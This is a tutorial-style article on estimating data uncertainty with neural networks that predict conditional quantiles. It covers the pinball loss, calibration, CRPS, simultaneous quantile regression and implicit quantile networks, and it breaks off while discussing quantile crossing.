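# Estimating data uncertainty with one network that predicts conditional quantiles

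## Data uncertainty and how a network can report it

A regression model predicts a number, called the target, from other facts, called the inputs. For example, it might predict a delivery time from the distance and the hour of the day. Most regression models output a single number, usually an estimate of the target's average for those inputs. Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, estimates the value that the target falls below with a chosen probability. A neural network can learn to output several of these values, called quantiles, which together describe how widely the target varies.

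Conditional quantiles describe data uncertainty, which is the variation in the target that remains once the inputs are known. More data of the same kind cannot remove it. Much of the literature calls it aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a courier needs three minutes per kilometre when nothing goes wrong. Traffic and parking add a delay, which is usually short and occasionally very long. Let the delay follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute per kilometre. An order from 2 km away takes 8 minutes on average, and an order from 10 km away takes 40. A model that outputs 8 and 40 has the averages right, but half of the 10 km orders arrive within 37 minutes, and one in twenty takes more than an hour.

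Real travel times behave similarly. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,738 ambulance trips in southern Sweden. Half took less than 31 minutes, 5% took more than 70, and 1% took more than 94. Some of that spread comes from differences in route length, and some of the longest times may only mean that a crew registered its arrival late. But times still varied substantially among trips on the same route at the same hour. In *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks*, Nazemi, Labbe and colleagues (2026) found that the skew of travel times after a disruption in the Montréal metro changes with the distance travelled. Travel times between stations are nearly constant, so most of the variation comes from the stops, and longer journeys have more stops.

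The spread around a prediction can change a decision. Abid and colleagues imagine two ambulances, A and B, and a patient who needs help within 12 minutes. The predicted travel time is 10 ± 5 minutes for A and 11 ± 1 minutes for B. B is the safer choice, despite its longer predicted time, because A could take up to 15 minutes and B should take at most 12.

A user who wants a single number may still want something other than the average. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, forecast delivery dates from a retailer's order records. When they replaced the median of one predicted distribution with a quantile chosen to penalise late errors more, the share of late deliveries that the forecast caught rose from 73% to 79%, but the share of orders with exactly the right day fell from 60% to 54%. Which forecast is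 better depends on how serious a missed delay is, and a model that outputs only an average doesn't let the user choose between them.

### The conditional distribution and its quantiles

Write X for the inputs and Y for the target. For one particular input x, the conditional distribution of Y gives the probability of every possible outcome. Its cumulative distribution function is

F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x),

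the probability that the target is at most y. For the courier, F(y | x) = 1 − exp(−(y − 3x)/x) when y is at least 3x, and zero below that, with x in kilometres and y in minutes.

The quantile function answers the reverse question. One picks a probability τ between 0 and 1, the quantile level, and asks for the matching value of the target:

Q(τ | x) = inf{ y : F(y | x) ≥ τ }.

Here "inf" means the smallest y at which F has reached τ. When F rises continuously, Q is its inverse, but the inf is needed when F rises in jumps. If a parcel has a 70% chance of arriving on time, a 20% chance of coming one day late and a 10% chance of coming two days late, then F jumps from 0.7 to 0.9 and never equals 0.8. The 80% quantile is still defined as one day late, the smallest delay at which F has reached 0.8.

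Solving the courier's formula for y gives Q(τ | x) = x(3 − ln(1 − τ)), and from this come the following values in minutes:

| Distance | Mean | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 km | 40.0 | 30.5 | 36.9 | 60.0 | 29.4 |

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the target with a stated probability, and one can read it from such a table. At 10 km, 5% of deliveries take less than 30.5 minutes and 5% take more than 60.0, so 90% fall between the two. In general, the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 bound an interval with probability 1 − α. The 10 km interval extends 6 minutes below the median and 23 minutes above it, and a single "plus or minus" margin cannot express this asymmetry.

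Equal tails are a convention. The range from 30 to 53 minutes also contains 90% of the 10 km deliveries, and it is 6 minutes narrower than the equal-tailed range because it leaves out only the slowest 10%.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A trained network only estimates these quantiles, so its intervals need checking against new data. Let C(x) be the interval the model outputs for input x. Marginal coverage is the probability P(Y ∈ C(X)), an average over all inputs and outcomes. Conditional coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), the probability for one given input. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient cares how reliable a test is in her own case and the average is of little use to her.

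Marginal and conditional coverage can differ widely. Suppose half of the courier's orders come from 2 km away and half from 10 km, and a model always outputs a 16.1-minute window starting at the fastest possible time. The window contains nearly all of the short deliveries but only 80% of the long ones. Marginal coverage is 90%, which matches the target, but the failure rate for customers at 10 km is twice the target rate.

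A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For a single interval, this means correct coverage. For a whole predicted distribution F̂, *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) uses a standard criterion. F̂(Y | X), computed at the observed outcome, should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 10% of outcomes should fall below their predicted 10% quantile, 20% below their predicted 20% quantile, and so on.

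A forecast can be perfectly calibrated even if it ignores the inputs, as Ye and colleagues note. For the courier, such a forecast would give every customer the range from 6.2 to 53.0 minutes, the 5% and 95% quantiles of all orders pooled. That range contains 90% of deliveries overall and, in this example, 90% at each distance, but it is too wide to help customers plan their afternoon. It lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predicted intervals or distributions. The intervals in the table have the same coverage but an average width of 17.7 minutes, compared with 46.8 minutes for the pooled range.

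Researchers therefore look for the narrowest intervals among those with the right coverage. In tests by Ye and colleagues, two methods produced 95% intervals that covered 95.3% of deliveries. One applied the same set of past errors to every order, and its intervals averaged 4.6 days. The other used only the errors from orders with similar predictions, which cut the average to 4.2 days.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

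A prediction can also be wrong because the model has learned too little. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate how it differs from data uncertainty with a coin and a word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however many tosses they have watched. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they can look it up in a dictionary.

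The boundary between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on which inputs the model receives. If the courier's model also received live traffic reports, it could predict part of the delay, and the conditional distribution would narrow even though nothing on the road had changed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two notions depend on context and have no absolute meaning. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a table of data, where adding rows (cases) reduces model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Adding columns (facts about each case) can reduce data uncertainty but usually increases model uncertainty, because the model has more to learn. The paper therefore avoids the common description of data uncertainty as "irreducible".

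Extra columns reduce data uncertainty on average, but they can increase it for a single case. In an example from Heiss and colleagues, a small flat listed at ten million dollars looks almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue may move the chance of a sale close to one half, where the outcome is most uncertain.

In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) measured how the split between data and model uncertainty changed with the inputs and the amount of training data, using house prices in Ames, Iowa. Their method estimates data uncertainty by quantile regression and model uncertainty from the disagreement among models fitted to resampled data, then weights the two parts using held-out sales. When the models had only two inputs, the model part was 0.03 times the size of the data part. With all the inputs, it was 7.7 times the size of the data part, and the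 average width of the 90% intervals fell from about $95,000 to $56,000. Training on only a fifth of the sales, with all the inputs, raised the ratio to 250. The size of that last ratio means little because the weight had hit the upper limit of the range they searched, but an increase is expected with less training data.

Quantile outputs estimate only data uncertainty. If the training data contains few 10 km orders, the network may output a narrow but wrong interval for them, and users can't detect the error from the interval alone.

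### Two kinds of output head

A neural network turns its inputs into internal features, layer by layer, and its last layer or layers, called the output head, turn those features into a prediction. An ordinary regression head outputs one number. To express data uncertainty, the head must output something that determines a distribution, or at least part of one.

A parametric head outputs the parameters of a distribution whose family the designer has chosen in advance. In the most common version, one branch outputs a mean and another a variance, which together define a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes this as a two-head architecture in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The two numbers determine every quantile, including those far out in the tails, but the quantiles can be wrong if the data don't have the assumed shape. For the 10 km deliveries, a normal distribution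 with the correct mean of 40 minutes and the correct standard deviation of 10 has a 90% interval from 23.6 to 56.4 minutes. No delivery can take less than 30 minutes, so the bottom of that interval is empty, and 7% of deliveries take longer than 56.4 minutes when only 5% should. The literature review in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* (2026) describes the same faults in early work on road travel times, which assumed normality even though real times are positive, skewed to the right and heavy-tailed. A designer who knows this can choose a better family, such as the skewed distributions that Nazemi and colleagues used for the metro.

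A quantile head outputs the quantiles themselves, for example at the levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so the designer doesn't have to choose a distribution family. It is trained with the pinball loss, an asymmetric version of the absolute error. The quantiles can be any distance apart, so the head can represent a long right tail without special handling. However, three quantiles don't determine the rest of the distribution, such as how long the slowest 1% of deliveries take. In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) removed the fixed list of levels by making the level τ an input to the network, so the user can request any level after training. They called this method simultaneous quantile regression (SQR). Unlike a parametric head, a quantile head can also produce quantile crossing, where the predicted value for a higher level is below the value for a lower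 one.

Both designs are in current use, and there are others. Izbicki and Rodrigues compared recent large pretrained models for tabular data. One of these, TabICL, outputs quantiles, while another, TabPFN, divides the target's range into bins and outputs a probability for each.

### One network or several

Either head works within a single network that is trained once and makes each prediction in one pass. Many other methods of estimating uncertainty require more computation. An ensemble consists of several networks, typically five according to Valdenegro-Toro, which differ only in their random starting weights. The training time and storage it needs grow with the number of networks, and every prediction requires a pass through each of them. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same input, each time with a different random set of its internal units switched off.

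Ensembles can require a lot of computation. In text classification, Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles of up to 50 models. They found that a better calibration method let an ensemble of five outperform some of the largest, with about a tenth of the computation per prediction. Five models still need five times as much computation as one, which matters on a phone or in a system that makes millions of forecasts a day. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz proposed SQR partly to avoid this extra computation.

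The extra networks mainly provide an estimate of model uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues compare the members of an ensemble to doctors. If every doctor says the case is too unclear to call, the uncertainty comes from the data; if each confidently gives a different diagnosis, it comes from gaps in the doctors' knowledge. An ensemble whose members each output only an average can measure only the disagreement between them. With enough of the courier's orders to train on, the members would all converge on 40 minutes for a 10 km delivery, and their disagreement would shrink towards zero even though deliveries still took anywhere from half an hour to more than an hour. Each member needs its own parametric or quantile head to capture that variation.

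## The pinball loss and why its minimum is a quantile

The training data for a quantile head contains one delivery time for each past order, but not the time within which 95% of such orders would arrive. The network can still learn that quantile by minimizing the pinball loss, which scores each prediction against a single outcome. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the quantile.

For a target y, a prediction ŷ and a quantile level τ, the loss is

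ℓ_τ(y, ŷ) = τ(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if y < ŷ.

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction that is one minute too low and 0.1 for one that is one minute too high. Because low predictions are penalized nine times as heavily, the prediction that minimizes the average loss is usually too high. A courier firm faces the same trade-off if each minute of lateness costs it nine times as much as each minute of slack in its promises. For a 10 km order, it should promise 53 minutes, the 90% quantile of the delivery time.

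### Deriving the minimum

Take one fixed input, and let F be the cumulative distribution function of the target for that input. The expected loss has one part for outcomes below the prediction and another for outcomes above it:

L(ŷ) = (1 − τ) E[(ŷ − Y)₊] + τ E[(Y − ŷ)₊],

where (a)₊ equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise.

Now raise the prediction slightly. A share F(ŷ) of the outcomes lies at or below it, and the distance to each of them grows, so the first part rises at the rate (1 − τ)F(ŷ). The other outcomes, a share 1 − F(ŷ), get closer, so the second part falls at the rate τ(1 − F(ŷ)). The net rate of change is

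L′(ŷ) = (1 − τ)F(ŷ) − τ(1 − F(ŷ)) = F(ŷ) − τ.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz reach the same result by differentiating the integrals. The derivative is negative while F(ŷ) is less than τ and positive once F(ŷ) exceeds τ, so the minimum lies where F(ŷ) = τ, which makes ŷ the τ-quantile. Because F never decreases, the expected loss is convex in the prediction and has no other local minima.

Adding up the derivative between the quantile q and some other prediction gives the price of a mistake:

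L(ŷ) − L(q) = ∫ (F(s) − τ) ds, with s running from q to ŷ.

This excess loss is small when F is nearly flat around the quantile, which matters for extreme levels.

### An example with five numbers

Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model must output one number for all of them. The table gives the loss summed over the five values.

| Prediction | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
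| 1 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At τ = 0.9 and a prediction of 4, the value 10 is 6 above the prediction and adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the loss. The values 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 1 below the prediction and together add 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, for a total of 6.0. At a prediction of 10, no values lie above, and the four lower values give a loss of 0.1 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6) = 3.0. Between 4 and 10, each unit added to the prediction increases the loss from the four lower values by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and reduces the loss from the value 10 by 0.9, so the total falls. Beyond 10 the total rises, so the minimum is at 10. This matches the definition of the 0.9 quantile, since only 80% of the values are at most 4, and 10 is the first value at which the share reaches at least 90%.

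At τ = 0.8 the loss is 6.0 for every prediction from 4 to 10. Exactly 80% of the values lie at or below any number in the gap between 4 and 10, so each of these numbers is an 80% quantile. The "inf" in the definition of Q selects the smallest, 4. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, prove that in general the predictions that minimise the expected loss are exactly the τ-quantiles, whether there is one or a whole interval of them.

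At τ = 0.5 the pinball loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, so it equals half the absolute error. The prediction that minimises it is the median, 3, rather than the mean, 4, which minimises the squared error.

*Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) shows the effect of changing the loss on an existing network that estimates tree height from satellite images. The network was first trained with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and its estimates were above the measured height in 58% of cases. After further training with the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, the share was 50%, as it should be for a median. The mean absolute error stayed at 1.90 metres.

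### The gradient and outliers

A network learns by adjusting its weights according to the derivative of the loss. For one training example, the derivative of the pinball loss with respect to the prediction is

−τ if y > ŷ, and 1 − τ if y < ŷ.

The loss has a kink at y = ŷ, where any value between these two can be used as the derivative. The size of the derivative depends only on which side of the prediction the target falls. If the network predicts 60 minutes, a delivery that takes 61 minutes and one that takes 600 lead to the same adjustment. Under squared error, the derivative would be 540 times as large for the second delivery.

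The pinball loss is Lipschitz with constant max(τ, 1 − τ), so changing the prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most that amount. The proofs in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) use this property to bound how much the loss can vary from one example to another.

The bounded gradient makes the estimates robust to outliers, to a degree that depends on the quantile level. If the 10 in the example becomes 1,000, the median stays at 3 while the mean jumps from 4 to 202. The 90% quantile also jumps, from 10 to 1,000, because it is the largest of the five values. A high quantile is robust only if there are no more outliers than values that normally lie above it. In the Swedish ambulance data, late registration may explain some of the longest trips. Such errors would hardly affect an estimated median, but they could badly distort a 99%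 quantile.

A constant gradient also means that, even when the prediction equals the quantile, each example still contributes a gradient of −τ or 1 − τ. These gradients cancel only on average, so the training steps have to shrink over time, or the prediction keeps fluctuating around the quantile.

### Other losses with the same minimum

The pinball loss is one of many losses that quantiles minimise. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, review the general form, which is

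(1{y < ŷ} − τ)(g(ŷ) − g(y)),

where 1{y < ŷ} is 1 if the target is below the prediction and 0 otherwise, and g is any non-decreasing function. Setting g(t) = t gives the pinball loss. Setting g(t) = log t gives the pinball loss on a logarithmic scale, where errors count in proportion to the delivery time. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, both lead to the same quantile. An imperfect network has to make compromises, and the choice of g affects where it makes them.

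All these losses reward sharpness as well as calibration. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 90% quantile of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, over 5,136 hours. The forecasts were at or above the actual speed 89.7% of the time for one method and 90.9% for the other, so both were well calibrated. But the first method's forecasts were lower on average, at 9.2 metres per second compared with 9.7, and it scored better.

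The losses at the two ends of a 90% prediction interval, whose levels are 0.05 and 0.95, add up to 5% of the interval's width plus the distance, if any, by which the target misses the interval. The trade-off is that a wider interval increases the first term but misses less often. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, uses this sum as its interval score.

### From single levels to a whole distribution

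Quantiles at every level together determine the whole distribution. Statisticians judge a forecast of a distribution with a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty S(P, y) to the predicted distribution P when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, whatever that distribution is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

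A standard choice for numerical targets is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a predicted distribution function F̂ it is

CRPS(F̂, y) = ∫ (F̂(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels:

CRPS(F̂, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ ℓ_τ(y, Q̂(τ)) dτ,

where Q̂ is the quantile function of F̂. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits this form to a 2007 paper on hydrological forecasts by Francesco Laio and Stefania Tamea.

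The pinball loss at level τ is the distance between Q̂(τ) and y, multiplied by τ if Q̂(τ) is below y and by 1 − τ if it is above. We can write this distance as an integral over the positions z between Q̂(τ) and y, then integrate over τ first at each fixed z. When z is below y, the levels with Q̂(τ) ≤ z contribute. These run from 0 to F̂(z), and their weights integrate to ∫ τ dτ = F̂(z)²/2. When z is above y, the levels from F̂(z) to 1 contribute, and their weights integrate to (1 − F̂(z))²/2. Both results equal (F̂(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²/2, so integrating over z shows that the pinball loss integrated over all levels is half the CRPS.

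The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. It has the same unit as the target, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. For the courier's 10 km orders, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 5.00 minutes. The normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation scores 5.26. The best single number, the median of 36.9 minutes, scores 6.93.

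Some plausible scores are not minimized by the true quantiles. Gneiting and Raftery consider replacing the pinball loss with the squared error (Q̂(τ) − y)², averaged over all quantile levels τ. The expected score is then best when every predicted quantile equals the mean, so a network trained this way would learn to predict no spread.

Waghmare and Ziegel also give a version of the result for regression. A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its expected value, averaged over inputs, is lowest only for the true conditional distribution at almost every input. Training a network on all quantile levels at once, which SQR does by drawing levels at random, therefore fits the whole conditional distribution.

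Evaluations usually use a finite set of quantile levels. For instance, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) approximates the CRPS from the available quantiles. According to *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), the approximation converges to the CRPS as evenly spaced levels get closer together.

### Why extreme quantiles are hard to learn

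Suppose one estimates a quantile from n independent outcomes for the same input, by taking the matching quantile of the sample. When n is large, the variance of the estimate is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²),

where f is the density of the target at the true quantile, which must be positive. The numerator comes from counting. The share of the sample that falls below the true quantile averages τ, but it fluctuates with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The density converts this into an error in the target's own units. F rises by about f per unit, so a share that is off by δ shifts the estimate by about δ/f.

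For 400 of the courier's 10 km orders, the formula gives these standard errors (the square root of the variance):

| Level | True quantile (min) | Density (per min) | Standard error (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.5 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 36.9 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 60.0 | 0.005 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 76.1 | 0.001 | 5.0 |

Moving from the median to the 99% quantile makes τ(1 − τ) about 25 times smaller, which helps, but it makes f² 2,500 times smaller. Estimating the 99% quantile as precisely as the median would therefore take 99 times as many orders. The 5% quantile is the easiest of the four to estimate because many delivery times are close to the fastest possible one. Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate when data is sparse around them, as it is in both tails of a normal distribution. At still more extreme levels, the formula no longer holds. In a sample of 400 orders, only 0.4 are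 expected to exceed the 99.9% quantile, so the sample provides little information about where it lies.

Training data rarely contain 400 orders with identical inputs. A network's estimate also draws on similar orders, so the formula is only a rough guide to its errors. The scarcity of targets above a high quantile also affects training. Networks are usually trained on small batches, and at τ = 0.99 a batch of 32 has a 72% chance of containing no target above the true quantile. Most batches therefore push a correct prediction slightly down, and the rest push it sharply up.

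Errors in the tail are also harder to notice. Predicting 5 minutes below the courier's median raises the expected loss by 0.74 minutes, while predicting 5 minutes below the 95% quantile raises it by only 0.07. A developer who compares two networks by their pinball loss at a high quantile level may see almost no difference between a good one and a poor one.

### What the theory guarantees

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true quantile as the amount of data grows. A model trained with the pinball loss is consistent if its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value and a loss close to that value implies predictions close to the quantile.

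The second step can fail. Steinwart and Christmann point out that, in general, a nearly minimal loss implies closeness only in a very weak sense. Their self-calibration inequality gives conditions for something stronger. The idea is easiest to see at one input. If the density is at least b everywhere between the quantile and a prediction that is off by ε, then F moves away from τ at a rate of at least b, and the excess loss is at least bε²/2. Turned around,

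ε ≤ √(2 × excess loss / b).

Reducing the excess loss to a quarter thus halves the guaranteed limit on the error. Steinwart and Christmann extend this to an average over inputs. In the most common case, their inequality is

‖Q̂_τ − Q_τ‖_r ≤ 2 ‖1/γ‖_p^{1/2} × √(excess loss), with r = 2p/(p + 1).

The left side is an average size of the error in the predicted quantile, and γ(x) measures how much probability lies close to the quantile at input x. The exponent p describes how evenly this condition holds across inputs. If γ(x) is at least some positive constant at every input, p can be infinite, and the left side becomes the root-mean-square error.

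The inequality requires the target to stay within fixed limits. The courier's exponential delay has no upper limit, but a one-day cap on deliveries would fix this. The inequality also requires enough probability on both sides of the quantile, and a density that stays above some positive value is sufficient. If the density falls to zero at the quantile, a weaker version holds, in which the error shrinks more slowly than the square root of the excess loss. If the quantile itself has positive probability, as when many parcels arrive exactly on time, the bound can be stronger.

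For the first step, *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the known rates. If the set of functions a model can represent is not too complex, its loss approaches the best loss in that set at a rate of about 1/√n. Under further conditions, and if the set contains the true quantile function, the average error in the quantile itself can shrink at nearly 1/√n. The paper cites 2022 work by Padilla and colleagues on networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs.

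Such results usually apply to the function with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find. They also describe averages over inputs like those in the training data, so the predicted quantile can still be far from the true one for rare inputs. They do not rule out coverage errors with any finite amount of data.

### From linear models to networks

Roger Boscovich fitted lines by minimising absolute errors in the 1750s, before least squares was developed. In 1978 Koenker and Bassett extended the idea from the median to every quantile level, using functions linear in the inputs. In 1992 Halbert White replaced the linear function with a neural network and proved that its estimates are consistent if the network grows at a suitable rate with the amount of data.

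James Taylor applied such networks to exchange rates in 2000. They took a volatility forecast and how long an investor holds a currency as inputs, and predicted quantiles of the return over that period. This avoided the usual assumption that returns follow a normal distribution. But each quantile level needed its own network, so even a single prediction interval required two.

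## Training one network to give every quantile

A single network can replace Taylor's separate networks if it has one output for each quantile level or takes the level as an input. Neither approach guarantees that the quantiles will be in the right order, so most systems add a correction.

### Three designs

Some methods still train separate networks. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, describe DeepQuantreg, a 2022 method that predicts how long patients survive. It trains one network per quantile level, which requires more computation. The networks are trained independently, so a patient's predicted 30% quantile can exceed the predicted 70% quantile.

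The second design is a single network with a fixed grid of outputs. All outputs share the hidden layers, and the last layer has one output q̂_k for each level τ_k in a list. According to *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021), adding a level takes only one more output node and one more term in the loss, which for one example is

ℓ_{τ₁}(y, q̂₁(x)) + ℓ_{τ₂}(y, q̂₂(x)) + … + ℓ_{τ_K}(y, q̂_K(x)).

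The number of quantile levels varies between networks. *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression* (2021) fits three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a network of 834 parameters. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) forecast time series at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and they report that quantile heads are now standard among leading pretrained forecasting models. TabICLv2 (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained model for tables, predicts 999 levels from 0.001 to 0.999.

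The third design, used by SQR, feeds τ into the network together with x, so the network computes a function f(x, τ) with a single output. If x stays fixed while τ moves from 0 to 1, the output traces the whole quantile function.

### The SQR algorithm

For n training examples, SQR minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ_τ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, τ))], with τ uniform between 0 and 1.

Evaluating the network at every level would take too long, so training replaces the expectation with random draws:

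1. Take a batch of training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. For each example, draw a fresh level τᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Feed xᵢ and τᵢ into the network to get the prediction f(xᵢ, τᵢ).
4. Compute the pinball loss at level τᵢ and average it over the batch.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce this average, then repeat with the next batch.

Suppose the batch contains a 10 km order that took 45 minutes, the sampled quantile level is τ = 0.8, and the network predicts 42 minutes. The loss is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the update pushes the prediction up. On the next pass through the data, the same order might come with τ = 0.3 and a prediction of 35 minutes. The loss is then 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, but the update pushes the prediction up less strongly because the gradient is −0.3 instead of −0.8.

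If the network is flexible enough, its best prediction at each level is the true quantile, as it would be for a network trained on that level alone. This would still hold if the levels were drawn from a non-uniform distribution that covered the whole range.

Drawing quantile levels uniformly gives the network little direct evidence about the extremes. Only one draw in 100 is above 0.99, and the target seldom exceeds a quantile that high, so both happen together for about one example in 20,000. With a fixed output at 0.99, the target is above the quantile for one example in 100. SQR's extreme quantiles therefore depend heavily on what the network has learned at lower levels. A developer who needs extreme quantiles can draw high levels more often.

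A 90% prediction interval runs from f(x, 0.05) to f(x, 0.95), so computing it takes two evaluations of the trained network. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz use the width of this interval as their measure of data uncertainty. They also point out that SQR can be added as an output layer to an existing network, including a pretrained one.

Feeding random levels τ into f(x, τ) produces random delivery times from the predicted distribution. Averaging f(x, τ) over levels between 0.9 and 1 estimates the mean of the slowest 10% of deliveries, which is 63 minutes for a 10 km order.

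### Implicit quantile networks

Researchers in reinforcement learning developed nearly the same design. An agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high return, the sum of its future rewards with later rewards counting for less. The return is partly random, and a standard agent called DQN estimates only the average return for each possible action. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network, IQN, that takes τ as an input and estimates the return's whole quantile function.

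The direct predecessor, QR-DQN, used fixed quantile levels. It divided the range of probabilities into equal slices and learned the quantile at the middle of each. With four outputs, the levels would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

In IQN, the first layers turn the game's screen into a vector of features. A separate branch turns τ into a vector of the same length, whose j-th entry is

φ_j(τ) = max(0, Σᵢ cos(πiτ) w_ij + b_j), with i running from 0 to 63,

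where the weights w and b are learned. Cosines with small i change slowly with τ, and those with large i can distinguish nearby levels. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and passes the result to its final layers. Dabney and colleagues chose multiplication because few layers remain at that point to combine the level with the features. In tests on six games, other ways of combining them made little difference.

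Training differs from SQR in three ways. The agent doesn't observe the full return, so the target is the immediate reward plus the network's own discounted prediction for the next state at another random quantile level. The pinball loss is smoothed to be quadratic for small errors, so minimizing it gives only an approximate quantile. Training also uses several random levels per example instead of one. In the six games, eight levels gave most of the long-term benefit, though using more sped up early learning.

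Across 57 Atari games, IQN's average score was 1,019% of a human player's, compared with 864% for QR-DQN. The medians were 218% and 193%. IQN reached QR-DQN's final level with half as much play. These scores measure how well the agents played, so they are only indirect evidence that IQN's quantiles were more accurate.

According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), some later work in this line forces the quantiles into order. *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) applies the cosine construction to general prediction problems outside reinforcement learning.

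### Cost and flexibility

The three designs compare as follows when a user needs K levels:

| Design | Networks to train | Computation per prediction | Levels available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | K | K full passes | The K trained levels |
| Fixed grid | 1 | One pass | The K trained levels, and others by interpolation |
| τ as an input | 1 | One pass through the layers before τ enters, then K through the rest | Any |

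The third design needs K full passes if τ enters at the first layer, so in a large network it is better to add τ at a late layer.

A fixed grid uses the data well because every example trains every output, while each draw in SQR trains only one level. Extra outputs also add relatively few weights. If the last hidden layer has 256 features, 999 outputs need about 257,000 weights, compared with around 28 million in all of TabICLv2.

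Dabney and colleagues argue that the number of outputs limits a grid's accuracy, whereas only the size of the network and the amount of training limit IQN's. The number of outputs matters less when the grid is fine. With 999 levels, the courier's quantiles at 10 km are 0.02 minutes apart near the median, so interpolating between them loses almost no accuracy. The grid still ends at 0.001 and 0.999, so it doesn't cover the levels 0.0005 and 0.9995 needed for a 99.9% interval. A network with τ as an input will return a number for both levels, but the training data contain hardly any evidence about them.

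The choice of optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight updates, may also matter. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that the common optimiser AdamW has little information for choosing its step sizes, because the pinball gradient doesn't reflect the size of an error. They instead train most of their network's weights with NorMuon, which rescales the updates for each neuron.

### Why predicted quantiles cross

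The courier's true 90% and 95% quantiles are 5.3x and 6.0x minutes for an order from x km away. Suppose we fit the two lines separately and get 0.6 + 5.2x and 0.1 + 6.0x. Both are close to the truth over most distances, but they cross at 0.625 km. For an order from 0.5 km away, the model predicts a 90% quantile of 3.2 minutes and a 95% quantile of 3.1 minutes, which is impossible because a distribution's 95% quantile can't be lower than its 90% quantile.

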